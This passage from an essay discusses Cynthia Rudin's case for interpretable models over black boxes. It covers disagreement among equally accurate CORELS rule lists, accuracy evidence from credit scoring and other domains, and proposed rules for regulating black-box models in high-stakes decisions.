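If many models are equally accurate, the developer's choice among them can decide someone's case. For example, CORELS produced rule lists from different parts of the Broward County data. Most had no rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, and so predicted no arrest for them, but others had a rule that predicted an arrest. A 24-year-old with two prior offences could get either prediction, depending on which tenth of the data the developers had set aside.

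Two models can disagree on as many cases as their errors add up to. If each misclassifies 10% of people, they can disagree on up to 20%. Two models with the error rate of the CORELS lists can disagree on up to 67%. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) lists ambiguity and discrepancy among the measures of how many people get conflicting predictions from equally good models.

The stated reason can change even when the prediction doesn't. Some of the lists contained the same rules in a different order. Every rule predicts an arrest, so the order doesn't affect the prediction. But a 19-year-old man with five prior offences would be given his age and sex as the reason under one order, and his record under another. Both reasons are true, and making a model interpretable doesn't determine which one he is given.

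Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the accurate model that makes the most sense to them, or add requirements without losing accuracy. That is reasonable for the organisation choosing the model, but the 24-year-old has less reason to welcome the variety unless someone can justify the choice on grounds other than accuracy.

One remedy is to compute all the good models instead of only one, which *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) does by extending CORELS. A court could then check whether nearly all accurate rule lists agreed about a defendant, and treat the prediction as unreliable if they were evenly split. It would still have to choose how far a rule list's accuracy could fall below the best one's, and a wider margin would usually produce more disagreement.

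### The evidence on accuracy

Credit scoring provides some of the best evidence for Rudin's argument. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models were just as accurate, and an additive model that needed no separate explanation won the FICO Recognition Prize.

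The company had seen something similar much earlier, when it was called Fair Isaac. In 2001, its employee Bruce Hoadley responded to a paper in which the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models generally have to be complex. Hoadley wrote that models with 27 to 36 characteristics had performed equally well. His large scorecard had also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception.

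In her 2025 essay, Rudin suggests that she and Breiman meant different things by "simple". Breiman was probably thinking of linear models and of trees built one split at a time, while she includes additive models and fully optimised trees. The pneumonia project fits this explanation. Neural networks clearly beat logistic regression there, but a later additive model matched boosted trees.

Interpretability can also improve a model's accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from old cable records and typed repair notes, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Logistic regression let power engineers see what the model was doing and point out faults in the data, and correcting those faults helped more than changing the algorithm.

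Other results are less favourable. When Angelino and colleagues predicted whether police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped in New York, CORELS found a smaller share of the weapons than logistic regression and two other methods, but gave fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the research on students who game maths software, patterns written with an expert's help scored 0.330 and an earlier machine-learning model scored 0.218, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human labels and 1 is perfect agreement. A later combination of several models, which used the expert's features, reached 0.376 but was harder to interpret.

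Much of the evidence that interpretable models can replace black boxes comes from Rudin and her collaborators, who develop interpretable methods. Rudin warns that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors and leave out datasets where it does badly. The same could happen in papers on interpretable models. The FICO result is less open to this objection because outsiders organised the competition and expected black boxes to win.

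Most of these tests also compared interpretable models with older competitors, such as random forests or the boosted trees of 2019. Their results don't show that a scorecard would match newer tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to a new one. Rudin's 2025 essay reports no comparison between the two. A bank can settle the question for its own data by testing both.

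For images, prototype networks suggest that developers can add some interpretable structure without losing much accuracy, but most of the network remains as complex as before. For open-ended language tasks, no interpretable model comes close to the performance of a large language model. Rudin's claim is therefore strongest when the data are tables of meaningful features and the outcomes are uncertain, as in most credit and bail decisions and some medical ones.

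### Two proposals for regulation

Rudin thinks companies will keep selling black boxes even where simple models work as well, because nobody can charge much for a model that consists of three published rules. She adds that these companies often don't suffer when their models make mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities in places where other models rated it as dangerous and people reported ash on their cars, and outsiders couldn't find out why.

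She puts forward two possible rules for high-stakes decisions:

- **A ban:** no organisation may use a black box if an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists.
- **A duty to report:** any organisation that introduces a black box must also publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

London's objection to preferring interpretable models in medicine doesn't apply to the ban, because the ban never requires a hospital to accept a less accurate model. But a regulator would have to decide what "the same level" of performance means. If two models disagree about 20% of people, detecting a difference of one percentage point in accuracy with reasonable confidence would take about 8,000 test cases, more than the number of people in the Broward County data. One model may also find more of the sick patients while the other raises fewer false alarms.

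The regulator would also have to define "interpretable", although Rudin argues that no single definition fits every field. If any linear model qualified, a company could comply with one that had thousands of features. Separate definitions for each field would be more sensible, but companies would try to influence them.

It is also hard to prove that no interpretable alternative exists. A company may fail to find one because it didn't look very hard. CORELS can prove that no rule list built from given conditions has a better combination of training error and length, but the proof doesn't cover additive models or better features. Rudin would make companies responsible for showing that a black box is necessary. This would give them a reason to search, but she says many organisations lack staff who can build interpretable models, and a small company may be one of them.

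Companies also object that they would lose the profits that pay for development. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public, and expects universities and charities to take on some of the work. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful projects.

Another objection is that people could game a published model. Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, people improve their scores by improving what the scores measure. This is true of a borrower who pays off debts, but it applies less well to tax audits, where people could use a published rule to hide income.

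The duty to report is easier to defend, because it bans nothing and lets buyers judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency. But a company gains by making the interpretable model look bad. Rudin expects fear of criticism to prevent this, though critics would need the data to show that a better interpretable model was possible. A regulator could test both models itself on data withheld from the company. If privacy rules allowed it to release training data as well, outsiders could submit their own interpretable models, as they did in the FICO competition.
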